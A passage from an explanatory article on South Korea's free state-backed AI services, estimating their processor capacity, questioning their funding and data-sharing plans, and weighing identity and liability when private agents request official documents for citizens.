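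So the services may not issue many documents at launch. Bae Kyung-hoon, the Minister of Science and ICT, told the Cabinet on 1 December that they would include agents connected to government systems, but he could have been describing the whole programme rather than the launch. Kakao seems most likely to offer certificates on the first day, since its version of the AI National Secretary already does.

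### Doubts about cost

In July Nam asked whether the government could afford unlimited free use, and estimated how many people its chips could serve. At the time the plan was to give each company 256 of Nvidia's B200 processors. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and Nam assumed that one processor could generate 10,000 of them a second with a medium-sized model. Each person would ask four questions a day and receive 500 tokens per answer, and demand at the busiest time would be six times the average. The formula is

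daily users = (processors × tokens per second × 86,400) ÷ (6 × tokens per user per day)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For 256 processors this gives about 18.4 million daily users.

The final allocation gave each company fewer processors. Kim and Han report a total of 512, with 256 for the top-ranked group and 128 for each of the other two. On Nam's assumptions, 128 processors would serve about 9.2 million people a day, and all 512 would serve about 37 million.

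Agents use many more tokens than simple answers do. To get an abstract, a model may have to interpret the request, choose a tool, read the result, ask about options and check its own work. If each person used 20,000 tokens a day instead of 2,000, the three groups could serve only about 3.7 million people. Nam also notes that some Korean models are far larger than the one in the calculation and would serve fewer people per processor. The companies also have to invest their own money, so the government's processors are only part of the capacity.

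Starting in 2027, according to Kim and Han, the government will extend its support to the cost of running the services and developing agents, then withdraw it gradually as the companies find their own income. This is an ordinary business plan for a general chatbot, but it is more worrying for public documents, because a company under pressure to earn money could put advertisements or loan offers next to a request for a bank certificate.

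On 1 December, President Lee also suggested that users could receive a "data dividend", an economic benefit in return for sharing records of how they use AI. Records from a service that also handles official business might reveal debts, illness or a divorce. Such a scheme would need to keep public requests separate from ordinary chats, or it would undercut the Interior Ministry's promise of deletion for AI Government24.

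Bae has defended the services on quality as well as price. He told the Cabinet that their technology was almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, and the next day he said they were on a par with global competitors. Neither report explains how quality was measured. Quality hardly matters for requesting the abstract, because a modest model can recognise the request, but it matters more for answering a long question about benefits.

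### Doubts about accountability and identity

Private agents have made the question of responsibility more urgent. Nam reported in November that Pickle, an agent app from a US-based Korean start-up, had gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days. The app books restaurants, arranges transport and phones customer service centres for its users. Nam also reported that some service providers had restricted AI agents because of worries about accountability, identity checks and personal data.

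Their caution is understandable. When an agent calls a company or logs in with someone's password, the company can't easily tell whether that person agreed to the particular request. A government office has the same problem with higher stakes, because an agent that can pass for a citizen can collect that citizen's records.

An official connection can solve much of this if the government strictly limits what it allows. The man would prove his identity to the government's system and approve one abstract for one recipient. The company's agent would then receive a permission that covers only this request and expires within minutes. It would never hold his password, and the government would have a record of what he approved. Han (2026) reports in *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year* that SK Telecom's group has promised to handle everything from authentication to application and payment for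 the user. The safety of that service depends largely on whether the agent gets this kind of limited permission or a general one.

The government has so far responded with plans. Han reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT presented plans for protecting personal information and securing the services at a meeting with the three groups on 4 September, and that linking public data and checking security were still to come. The Interior Ministry's planned ethics standards and impact assessment may also help, though it is unclear whether they will cover private companies that deliver public services.

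None of this settles who is liable. Suppose the man asks a company's agent for an abstract, the agent sends his bank the wrong document, and he loses a flat because his loan comes through a week late. The company could blame the government's data, the government could blame the company's model, and both could blame the man if he tapped "confirm" without reading the screen.
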